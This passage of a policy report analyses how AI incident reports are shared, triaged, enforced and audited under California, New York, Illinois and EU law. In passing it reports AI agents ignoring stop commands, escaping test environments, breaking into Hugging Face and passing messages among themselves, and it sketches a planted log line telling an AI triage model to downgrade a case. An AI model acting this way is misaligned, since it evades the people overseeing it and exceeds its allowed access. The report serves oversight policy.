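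Some secrecy is necessary. If OpenAI had published its agents' exact escape method before anyone fixed the flaw, it would have helped attackers. People disagree more about what other developers should be told, and whether the law should require companies to tell them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, prefers that companies share information about less serious events voluntarily. Its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a duty to report.

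The concern about penalties is reasonable, but little public evidence shows that the voluntary system works well. The Frontier Model Forum reports concrete safety improvements without describing any, and the Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that details of how companies used the agreement were unclear. Anthropic reviewed its 141,000 test runs only after the Hugging Face breach became public. If members had received earlier private warnings, these apparently did not prompt a similar review.

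Kolt and colleagues propose that the type of information should determine who receives it. Commercially sensitive details of how a company trains and deploys its models would go only to governments. Information about incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, since a new training method can be both a commercial secret and a safety measure.

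A forum post, *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, instead divides information by what each audience needs. The public would learn whether the company had paused access, who was investigating and when to expect the next update. Officials and independent evaluators would get a fuller account, and only people working on a fix or testing it would see details that could help someone repeat the attack. Anyone who withheld information would have to name a specific risk, and someone would later review the decision.

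That last condition is the most useful, because companies and officials have little reason to release old information voluntarily. A law could let a developer withhold technical details for six months, then require it to publish them or show that a particular danger remained. Other developers would then get the lessons even if the company preferred not to share them. GovAI notes that the EU does not currently require developers to share such lessons routinely across the industry.

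### Checking the repair

A developer can describe a repair in its report without showing that it works. OpenAI's repairs after the July outage, for example, did not stop its agents from breaking into Hugging Face about a week later.

California's four reporting items don't include corrective action. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems requires the developer to state what it has done, whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and, if so, whether the assessment is still adequate, but the form has no field for test results. Under the Code, the signatory is the first to judge whether its corrective measures are good enough.

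Testing a repair may take more work than companies expect. Suppose the warehouse developer changes its agent and then runs 100 tests without a failure. If the fault originally appeared once in 200 runs, an unrepaired agent would pass those 100 tests about 61% of the time. After 600 tests without a failure, the developer could be about 95% confident that the fault had become rarer. Showing a tenfold reduction would take about 6,000. The tests must also vary the situation, or the developer may fix only the case it tested.

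NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work, but following this advice is voluntary. GovAI proposes requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, with follow-up to make sure they carry out the changes.

The NTSB follows up on its recommendations at low cost by publishing the status of each one, including whether it considers the response acceptable. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it, although it can refuse to follow them. An AI regulator could keep a similar list, with a measurable target and a deadline for each repair. For the warehouse agent, the entry could require the developer to show by 1 June, in 6,000 varied tests, that the agent ignores fewer than one stop command in 2,000.

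## How regulators receive and sort reports

A report has no effect until someone at the receiving office reads it and decides how urgent it is. Most offices that receive AI incident reports are new to this work, and California's may have only two people to do it.

### The offices and their staff

In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mainly handles wildfires, earthquakes and the 911 system. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the whole office in the governor's proposed budget for 2026–27. Of that, $618,000 a year and two positions would go to setting up SB 53's channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries. In March 2026, committee staff recommended leaving the request open. The cost estimates that legislators had used for SB 53 left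 out Cal OES because of late amendments to the bill.

Cal OES already has a cybersecurity centre, which hosts the reporting portal, and a state warning centre that is staffed day and night. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report on California's law, now works at Cal OES. However, Singer and colleagues also list one writer who has moved to Anthropic and an adviser who has moved to OpenAI. Regulators have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies they oversee.

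Cal OES must review developers' reports, but the statute that Counsel Stack reproduces provides only that it "may" review reports from the public, so a busy office could lawfully leave those unread. That would be a serious loss, because outsiders were the first to notice some of the most important incidents of 2026, including the intrusion at Hugging Face and the edits to the German wiki. The law also requires the same four items in every report, so a victim has to state whether the incident was associated with a developer's internal use, which few victims could know.

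Cal OES's first annual summary is due to the Legislature and the governor on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It covers only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. Officials decided that the Hugging Face breach did not qualify, and Lost Coast Outpost reports that it is unclear whether any other incident of the year did, so the first summary could be almost empty. Legislators would then be unable to tell whether the year was safe or the legal definition was narrow. Cal OES could help them by including the number of reports it received and judged to fall outside the law.

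New York is creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office will review incident reports and risk assessments, write regulations and report every year to the governor and Legislature. As in California, reviewing reports from the public is optional. Davis Polk explains that large frontier developers will each pay a pro rata share of the office's running costs. If the office cost $4 million a year and eight companies split the bill equally, each would pay $500,000, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to owe the fee. An office funded this way can grow with its workload, while the money proposed for California's two positions comes from the state's general fund and competes with other state spending.

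The EU AI Office is much larger, with more than 125 staff in 2025 according to the European Commission, although that number includes people who fund research and promote the use of AI. The national market surveillance authorities are less ready, and most member states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 to name theirs. Some have divided the job among existing regulators. Ireland, for example, has named 15 authorities, so its reports will reach officials who know banking or medicine but may never see one another's cases.

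Gailmard, Spence and colleagues write in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that governments have far fewer resources than AI developers. The US government's AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic had secured $4 billion from Amazon alone. They add that state legislatures, which have led on AI regulation, mostly have no technical advisers of their own.

### How many analysts a regulator needs

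If a regulator received 3,010 reports a year and spent 20 hours on each, it would need 60,200 hours, or about 35 analysts working 1,700 hours a year. If it instead spent 200 hours on each of the ten most serious reports and half an hour on each of the rest, it would need 3,500 hours, or about two analysts. That matches the number of positions proposed for California, but those two people would also have to run the portal, read the internal-use summaries and write the annual summary.

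The smaller figure is right only if the regulator already knows which ten reports are the gravest. In practice, someone has to find them during the half-hour reading. Suppose this reading identifies nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 3,000. The regulator then has 69 reports that look grave, and investigating each for 200 hours would take nine analysts. It can avoid most of this work by first spending 20 hours on each flagged report. If this removes all the false alarms, the regulator needs about three analysts.

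| Method | Hours a year | Analysts | Grave incidents investigated for 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours for every report | 60,200 | 35 | None |
| 200 hours for the ten gravest, if known in advance; half an hour for the rest | 3,500 | 2 | 10 |
| Half an hour for all; 200 hours for each of the 69 flagged | 15,305 | 9 | 9 |
| Half an hour for all; 20 hours for the 69 flagged; 200 hours for the nine that prove grave | 4,685 | 3 | 9 |

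The half-hour review still misses one grave incident in ten, probably most often those the developer has misunderstood or described in reassuring terms. In half an hour, an analyst can read a California report but can't request logs, question an engineer or search for similar cases, and so has to rely on the company's description. If the developer in the earlier warehouse example had blamed the worker's broken arm on a faulty sensor, the incident would have looked like an ordinary industrial accident.

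Annual averages also don't show how much work arrives in the busiest weeks. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes 8,760 hours a year, so it needs at least five people, though a small regulator could use an existing emergency desk and keep a specialist on call. Surges are harder to plan for. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If 36 such reports arrived in three months and each needed 200 hours of work, they would take 7,200 hours, while two analysts together have 850 hours in that time.

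California may soon give Cal OES much broader duties and powers. Under Assembly Bill 1, the office would receive reports of such losses of control and could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. A second bill, SB 27, would let the office limit the computing resources that companies devote to frontier AI research and development. Officials would need more than a half-hour reading to decide whether to issue such orders.

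The state could bring in outside help when reports surge. Two recently signed laws set up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on both. Cal OES could contract with several of these organisations in advance, then choose one that has not recently worked for the developer under investigation.

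### What happened to medical-device reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than 2 million medical device reports a year. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. Reading each report for half an hour would take nearly 600 full-time analysts.

Auditors found problems when the system was far smaller. In 2009, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that the yearly number of reports had roughly doubled, from about 73,000 in 2003 to 150,000 in 2007, and that FDA staff did not consistently read new reports promptly. In 1986, when reporting was voluntary for hospitals, Congress's audit office found that they reported fewer than 1% of their device problems to the FDA.

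The FDA tried to reduce the volume of reports by letting some manufacturers report well-understood problems in periodic summaries, much as Arnold and Llerena propose for AI. It kept these summaries out of its public database. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that the database showed 84 injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while the summaries contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public figures would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the programme that year and released the old reports.

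Batching reports saved FDA staff time, and an AI regulator could reasonably use it for minor failures. The damage came from hiding the totals, so a regulator that accepts batches could publish the number of events for each type of failure, even if it withholds company names and technical details.

Even a published report can be filed under the wrong category. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Christina Lalani and colleagues used software to search the text of device reports for words associated with death. They estimated that about 23% of reports in which a patient had died were in a category other than "death", such as injury or malfunction, so an office that read only the reports marked as deaths would have missed them. The FDA also warns that its database contains incomplete, unverified and duplicate reports, and that nobody should use it to calculate how often a device fails.

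### Europe's data-breach notices

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to notify its national data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. DLA Piper counted an average of 443 notices a day across Europe in the year to January 2026, or about 160,000 a year. If each notice took 20 hours to handle, European authorities would need about 1,900 analysts for this task alone.

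Many data breach notices concern small mistakes. Ireland's data protection authority received 7,781 valid notices in 2024, and about half involved letters or emails sent to the wrong person. In 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect, the United Kingdom's authority was receiving about 500 calls a week about breaches. It said that roughly a third of the callers decided, after talking to its staff, that they did not need to report. A similar phone line would suit AI incidents, since a ten-minute call can spare both the company and the regulator an unnecessary report. The regulator should keep a note of each call, in case several companies describe the same seemingly harmless fault.

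Staff at data protection authorities described shortages of people and money in interviews for a 2024 report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency. Heavy complaint caseloads left some authorities with little time to start investigations of their own. An AI authority could likewise be so busy with reports from companies and the public that it fails to investigate developers that report nothing.

Gailmard and colleagues draw a similar lesson from other industries, warning that broad or vague duties can flood a system with poor data or discourage people from taking part. They recommend starting with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and leaving less serious ones to voluntary reporting. The device and data-breach figures support the warning about volume. However, the hospitals' record before Congress made their reports compulsory in 1990 is a reason to doubt that voluntary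 reporting would work.

### Sorting by software

Software can do some of this work cheaply. The simplest task is to find duplicates by matching dates, places and model versions. If a hospital, a patient and a developer all report one overdose, the regulator should open one file and keep all three accounts, since the differences between them may be useful. Merging separate incidents is more dangerous than missing a duplicate. If the same system causes two overdoses at one hospital in a week, careless matching could combine them and hide that the fault has recurred. Regulators could reduce both errors by issuing an incident number with the first report and asking everyone else who reports that incident to use it.

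Language models can also read free text and suggest a severity tier. They would probably catch many of the misfiled deaths that Lalani and colleagues found. But an AI incident report may include an agent's logs, and text in those logs may influence the model reading them. An attacker could plant a line in a log telling any AI system reading it to mark the case as minor. A sensible precaution is to let software move a report up the queue but never down, and to have a person check a random sample of those left at the bottom. If 1% of low-priority reports belonged higher, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. At two hours per report, checking the sample would take one analyst about a third of a working year.

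Software is most valuable for finding patterns in reports that look trivial one at a time. Drug regulators use the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of reports about one drug that mention a particular side effect, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

Suppose 110 of the regulator's 3,010 reports concern one version of a model, and 11 of those mention an ignored stop command. Among the other 2,900 reports, 29 mention one. The shares are 10% and 1%, so the ratio is 10. A common rule in drug safety is to look more closely when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases and the difference is statistically significant. This example easily meets all three conditions, even if none of the 11 reports involves an injury. Two analysts who read the reports separately, weeks apart, might never have connected them.

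A high ratio is only a reason to investigate. It doesn't show how often the fault occurs, because the regulator doesn't know how many commands the model obeyed. A news story about one accident can prompt many similar reports. A regulator that compares 200 model versions across 50 types of failure makes 10,000 comparisons, so even a 1% false-signal rate would produce 100 false signals.

The calculation also depends on what information the forms collect. California's four items do not include the model version, so Cal OES would have to ask developers for more information to do this calculation. The calculation also would not help an office that receives three reports a year. Its staff should read every report carefully, and the best way for them to find patterns is to combine their reports with those of other governments.

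### One incident, several governments

A serious incident can currently produce many separate reports. Suppose an agent built on a frontier model attacks hospital networks in California and France, injures patients and exposes their records. From January 2027, the developer might have to notify the five AI offices in the EU and the three states. The French hospital might have to report separately to the data protection authority and, under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, to a cybersecurity authority. No single office is certain to receive both the developer's account of which model was responsible and the hospital's account of who was hurt.

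A firm may also have to file several reports within the EU about one high-risk system. If the hiring tool from the earlier examples rejected disabled applicants in France, Spain and Poland, the firm could owe a report in each country, unless the AI Office takes over from national regulators for that type of system.

A large company can manage the paperwork. If the first report took ten hours and each of the other four took four, the total would be 26 hours. The greater burden is that lawyers must check several definitions and deadlines while engineers are trying to contain the failure. This would be much harder for a small maker of hiring software than for OpenAI.

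In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. A company would file once, and the system would pass the information to each authority entitled to it. The Commission designed it for cybersecurity and data-breach reports, so legislators would have to extend it to cover serious incidents under the AI Act. Under the same package, organisations would have to notify data protection authorities only of breaches likely to create a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Companies would still have to work out which laws apply. The portal would also hold descriptions of unfixed security flaws, which would make it an attractive target for hackers.

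US states have taken a different approach, under which a company can comply with a federal rule in place of the state's. In California it works as follows:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.
2. A developer declares that it intends to comply by following the federal standard.
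3. The developer then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets that standard. If it falls short, it violates California law.
4. If the federal standard no longer qualifies, Cal OES must revoke its regulation.

Because guidance documents are included, California could enforce federal guidance against a developer that had chosen it as its way of complying, even though such guidance is usually voluntary.

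This convenience could leave California with less information, because the federal standard does not have to require any report to the state. Cal OES might learn nothing about an incident in San Francisco and have nothing to put in its annual summary. New York avoids this by requiring developers that use a federal standard to send it copies of their federal reports. Sending a copy takes a company almost no effort, and California could add the same requirement.

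### The White House process

In October 2026, the federal government began to build its own reporting process. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on 9 October that the administration was demanding disclosure after Anthropic revealed incidents involving government systems. The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as the group's first "action", prompted by the visa applications.

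The task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, calling this a national security obligation. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Companies still have good reasons to comply, since the government is a major customer and can cause them trouble in other ways. But such a general demand gives them little help in deciding which events to report or to whom.

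The task force assigned those details to Emil Michael, a senior defence official and one of its vice chairs. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the system should warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and other problems. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan.

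On 12 November, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Members also discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical businesses could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Combining developers' and victims' reports would be useful because victims could reveal incidents that developers had missed. One legal basis for such sharing, a 2015 law that protects companies when they exchange information about cyber threats, was due to expire in December.

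Reports of jailbreaks could overwhelm the new system if Michael's standards define jailbreaks broadly. Users constantly try to get around chatbots' restrictions, and many succeed in trivial ways, such as making a model swear. A rule that covered only methods that reliably get a model to give dangerous help, for example with weapons or cyberattacks, would produce far fewer but more useful reports.

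Who receives the reports is just as important. An obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which has technical staff. But PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A developer might hesitate to send a candid account of its failures to people who answer to politicians, especially if it had quarrelled with them. The public might also suspect officials of treating a company leniently because the White House favoured it. An office with a legal duty to treat companies alike, and an inspector general to check that it does, would reduce both worries.

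California and New York could accept the White House process as equivalent only if it set out reporting standards in a law, regulation or guidance document. The October demand is too vague to compare with state law because it doesn't define an incident or include a form. Michael's finished standards might qualify if their definition and deadlines were at least as strict as the states'.

### Whether federal rules should replace state laws

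Congress could go further and override the state laws. The Great American AI Act, the bipartisan draft mentioned earlier, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years and create a federal framework. The new Congress could take up the draft after it begins on 3 January 2027. If the draft became law in July 2027, New York's and Illinois's reporting duties would have been in force for six months.

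It is unclear whether the draft would apply to incident reports. A duty to report an injury caused by a released model arguably regulates what happens after development, but a duty to report what a model did during training or internal testing is much closer to regulating development itself. The 2026 incidents that exposed gaps in state law mostly happened in training or testing, so the override could block the reports that California now wants to add.

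The practical case for a single federal system is strong. Companies would have to learn only one definition of a reportable incident and one deadline. One office would see every report, so it would be more likely to notice when several developers share a fault. Federal agencies can also compare an incident with secret intelligence about foreign hackers and warn other countries, which Cal OES cannot easily do. Even the federal government struggles to hire a competent team, so all 50 states are unlikely to succeed in hiring their own.

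Opponents doubt that the federal government would use the power. Newsom accuses it of leaving regulation to the companies. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies have warned of catastrophe while requesting changes that would free them from existing law, including an override of state laws and a regulator only for AI. Having a second office also helps because a state with its own copy of a report can still act if a federal agency ignores the report for political reasons or because of overwork.

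A federal system could still give states a role. Congress could set a single definition of an incident, a single form and a single deadline, and have the federal office send each report to any state where the harm occurred or the developer is based. Companies would then file once, and state attorneys general could still investigate. States would lose the freedom to demand more, which matters while nobody knows which definition is best. Congress could preserve some of that freedom by letting states require extra information about incidents within their borders.

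The timing of the switch from state to federal reporting matters more than the final design of the federal system. Under the states' equivalence clauses, a state's reporting rules give way only after officials determine that an adequate federal replacement exists. A federal override takes effect on the date in the statute, even if the federal office lacks staff, a working portal or the power to compel reports. Congress could prevent a gap in mandatory reporting by delaying the override of state reporting duties until the federal system has begun to receive and review mandatory reports.

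## Detecting and punishing failures to report

A regulator can see when a report is late or vague, but not when a company has failed to send one. A developer that files nothing for a year may have had no serious incidents, or it may have missed them, decided that they didn't meet the legal definition, or hidden them. Officials can't tell which until they hear about an incident from someone else.

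### Evidence from medicine

Nobody has measured how many AI incidents go unreported, because that would require a count of incidents that doesn't rely on reports. Medical researchers have made such counts for drug side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies used intensive data collection to find side effects, so the number found could be compared with the number reported to the official system. The median estimate was that 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

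Doctors did not reliably report even the worst cases. In general practice, the median share of side effects that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 cases over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme. Staff at one Australian hospital had reported 72% of severe skin reactions, so local practice seems to matter a great deal.

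Most failures to report have reasons other than concealment. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why health workers don't report. Not knowing what to report, or how, came up in 86% of the studies, lack of time or motivation in 85%, and fear of a lawsuit in 29%. In the survey *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 78% of those who had never filed a report said they would have if they had recognised a suspected reaction.

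The 94% figure doesn't apply directly to AI. A frontier developer has lawyers who know the law, and it should have few reportable incidents. But a developer has to report faults in its own product, while a doctor who reports a side effect is usually describing a fault in somebody else's. The reasons people fail to report probably apply to AI better than the rate does. A large fine can change the behaviour of a company that knows it has something to report, but a small maker of hiring software that has never heard of Article 73 needs a clear form and someone to call.

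A regulator could estimate how many AI incidents developers fail to report by comparing their reports with a list compiled by outside researchers. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, researchers find 25, and ten incidents are on both lists. The developers reported ten of the 25 that researchers found, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, there were about 100, including 45 that neither group found. The method assumes that the lists are independent. In practice, dramatic incidents are more likely to appear on both, which would make the estimate too low.

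### The penalties

| Law | Maximum penalty for failing to report | Who seeks or imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, through a court |
| **New York** | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General, through a court |
| **Illinois** | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General, through a court |
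| **EU, general-purpose models** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| **EU, high-risk systems** | Depends partly on national law | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |

The state penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under these laws for ignoring it. New York's fines were originally ten times as high, at $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

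The state laws also don't treat each additional day that an incident goes unreported as a new violation. Legislators in New York and Illinois could have set a daily penalty for hiding incidents, as they did with the $1,000 a day they charge large developers for failing to file a disclosure statement. A company that hides one incident for a year has therefore probably committed one reporting violation.

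A developer that fails to report an incident may also have broken other rules. Large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks, which must cover how they respond to critical safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on external reporting. A developer could face separate penalties for the missing report, for ignoring its framework, and for any misleading public statements about the risk.

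According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Office spent a year receiving information from developers of general-purpose models and holding technical discussions with them before the power to fine them began in August 2026. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a fine must reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and the Commission must take into account any commitments made under a code of practice. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information.

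The penalty for failing to report is less clear for high-risk systems. Article 99 of the Act lists the provisions that carry a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, and the list omits Article 73, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. It does include Article 16, which requires developers to have a quality management system with procedures for reporting such incidents. An authority could therefore fine a company that had no such procedures, but a company that had them and ignored them once might face only whatever penalty national law provides.

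### When silence is cheaper

A developer that cares only about money gains by staying silent when

*p* × *F* < *C*

where *p* is the chance that the authorities find out, *F* is the fine and *C* is what reporting would cost. At a 30% chance of detection, a $1 million fine weighs only $300,000 in the decision. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, a fine of 3% is $1.5 billion, which weighs $450 million.

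Writing a short report costs almost nothing. *C* is mostly the cost of what may follow it, such as an investigation, a delayed product or a lawsuit that relies on the report. The table below uses an assumed total of $5 million for these costs.

| What the company loses if the authorities find out | Expected cost of silence at a 30% chance | Chance of detection above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
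| **$1 million:** California's maximum | $0.3 million | None; silence is always cheaper |
| **$3 million:** New York's or Illinois's maximum for a later violation | $0.9 million | None; silence is always cheaper |
| **$30 million:** New York's original maximum for a later violation | $9 million | 17% |
| **$41 million:** California's maximum plus $40 million in lost business and damages | $12.3 million | 12% |
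| **$1.5 billion:** the EU's maximum at a $50 billion turnover | $450 million | 0.3% |

On these assumptions, better detection alone can't make the state fines effective, because the fine would cost the company less than reporting even if detection were certain. The EU could deter failures to report with a fine far below its maximum. At a 30% chance of detection, a fine of about $17 million, or 0.03% of the company's turnover, would be enough.

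The fourth row shows why many companies would report even in California. If concealment becomes public, the company can lose customers, staff and the trust of officials, and a jury may award more in damages. Only the extra loss from concealment belongs in the calculation, since some customers would leave after any serious incident. Hiding an incident also causes problems even if nobody finds out, because managers have to keep employees quiet and engineers can't freely warn other teams about the fault.

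Uber's experience shows how much more a company can lose by concealing an incident. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million of its riders and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and said nothing for a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. Personal liability matters because the manager who decides whether to report may care more about a criminal record than about the company's fine.

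AI developers also face claims under laws that are not specific to AI. State attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in a letter about the Hugging Face breach that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve all relevant records. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company.

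These lawsuits can discourage reporting as well as concealment. If a plaintiff can use an incident report to show that a company knew of a danger, every honest report increases *C*. Heavier fines for hiding known incidents also give companies more reason not to look for incidents.

### Lower penalties for those who report

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a government can save enforcement effort without weakening deterrence by setting the fine for self-reported violations slightly below what violators would pay on average if they stayed silent.

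Suppose breaking a safety rule carries a fine of $10 million and the regulator catches 30% of violators. A company that breaks the rule and says nothing expects to lose $3 million. If the fine is $2.9 million for a company that reports itself, reporting is slightly cheaper. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so companies have nearly the same reason to obey it.

The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to catch companies that have already reported. If 100 companies broke the rule and each investigation cost $200,000, investigating 30 of them would cost $6 million. If 90 reported themselves, the regulator could keep the same 30% chance of detection by investigating three of the other ten, for $600,000. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a known amount instead of risking a $10 million penalty.

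The saving depends on how well the regulator can narrow its search. If those 100 violators were hidden among 900 innocent companies, the regulator would have to randomly investigate 300 of the 1,000 companies before the discount and 273 of the remaining 910 after it. Self-reporting therefore saves more effort where an outside sign, such as a hacked victim, points to a few suspects.

The size of the discount also has to match the real chance of detection, so the discount can't replace efforts to detect violations. If companies believed the chance was only 5%, staying silent would cost them $500,000 on average, and few would report and pay $2.9 million instead.

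The state laws don't fit this theory well. They set a fine for failing to report an incident, but none for the incident itself, so a company that reports on time pays nothing under the reporting rule. However, its report could reveal another violation, such as failing to build a safeguard that it promised in its framework. A discount would be most useful for violations that a company discloses in a prompt report.

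### Employees

Employees may know about an incident months before officials do. California's law protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team probably qualifies, but an engineer who trains models and notices agents passing messages to one another may not. Outside contractors are not covered because they are not employees.

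Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Cal OES, the office that receives incident reports, is not among them, although Illinois included its own agency. The employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The law's high threshold for catastrophic risk also applies to the second ground.

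Other staff keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a legal violation. The law protects fewer disclosures when the reporting rules are narrow. Suppose an ordinary OpenAI engineer had told the state in June 2026 that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The law would have protected the engineer only if they reasonably believed that this was illegal, and this probably didn't break SB 53's reporting rule.

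The law requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each person who uses it every month, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter. If a covered employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

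California also offers whistleblowers no reward. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The same share of California's maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, which is little compensation for ending a career at a frontier company.

Illinois copied California's whistleblower protections, while New York's AI law has none (DLA Piper, 2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version left out both these protections and the outside audits in earlier drafts. New York's general labour law partly fills this gap by protecting workers, including some contractors, who disclose a substantial danger to public safety.

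The EU protects whistleblowers more broadly. Its general whistleblower directive applies to violations of the AI Act and covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. The AI Office also runs a secure whistleblower tool and treats reports as confidential, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Victims, researchers and audits

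People outside the company are the cheapest source of leads because the regulator doesn't have to pay them. The AI Office has a complaint tool for individuals and businesses, and a separate channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models. Those companies are well placed to notice faults because they use the model every day, but they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

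A regulator can find incidents that developers may have failed to report by comparing victims' reports with developers' reports. When a victim reports an attack by an unknown AI agent, an analyst can wait until the legal deadline for developers to report it has passed, then check whether any has. If none has, the regulator can write to every frontier developer and ask whether its models were involved. There are few enough of these companies for one person to send the letters in a day.

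A company that files no report can later say that it misjudged the definition of a reportable incident, but this excuse is much weaker if it has also answered a direct question falsely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three increasingly strong powers, the first of which is a formal request for information. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the AI Office can also seek access to a model for evaluation or require corrective measures.

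States could get a similar effect by requiring a senior officer to sign a quarterly statement that the company has reported every incident it had to. The officer would then have a personal reason to ask staff what had gone wrong. Large developers already send summaries of internal-use risks on roughly that schedule, so the statement would add a single page of paperwork.

Audits can check whether such statements are true. Suppose a developer's internal system contains 200 incident records from the past quarter, two of which the company should have reported. An auditor who reads 50 at random has a 44% chance of finding at least one of those two, and one who reads 100 has a 75% chance. At two hours a record, the smaller sample takes 100 hours. The auditor would probably find more in the same time by choosing records that mention outside networks or disabled controls. Sampling can't reveal incidents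 that staff never recorded, so the auditor should also compare the records with security alerts and customer complaints.

Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, but it is somewhat unclear whether the audits cover incident reporting. Auditors must check compliance with "this Section", which deals with safety frameworks and transparency, while incident reporting is in the next section. Elsewhere, the law accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits of "critical safety incident reporting" equivalent to the state's own, which suggests that legislators thought their audits included it. Auditors can still examine much of this subject through the framework's provisions on critical safety incidents, but a one-line amendment would settle the question.

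Auditors can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make their fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays them. An auditor that wants to be hired again next year has some reason to accept a narrow reading of what the developer had to report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

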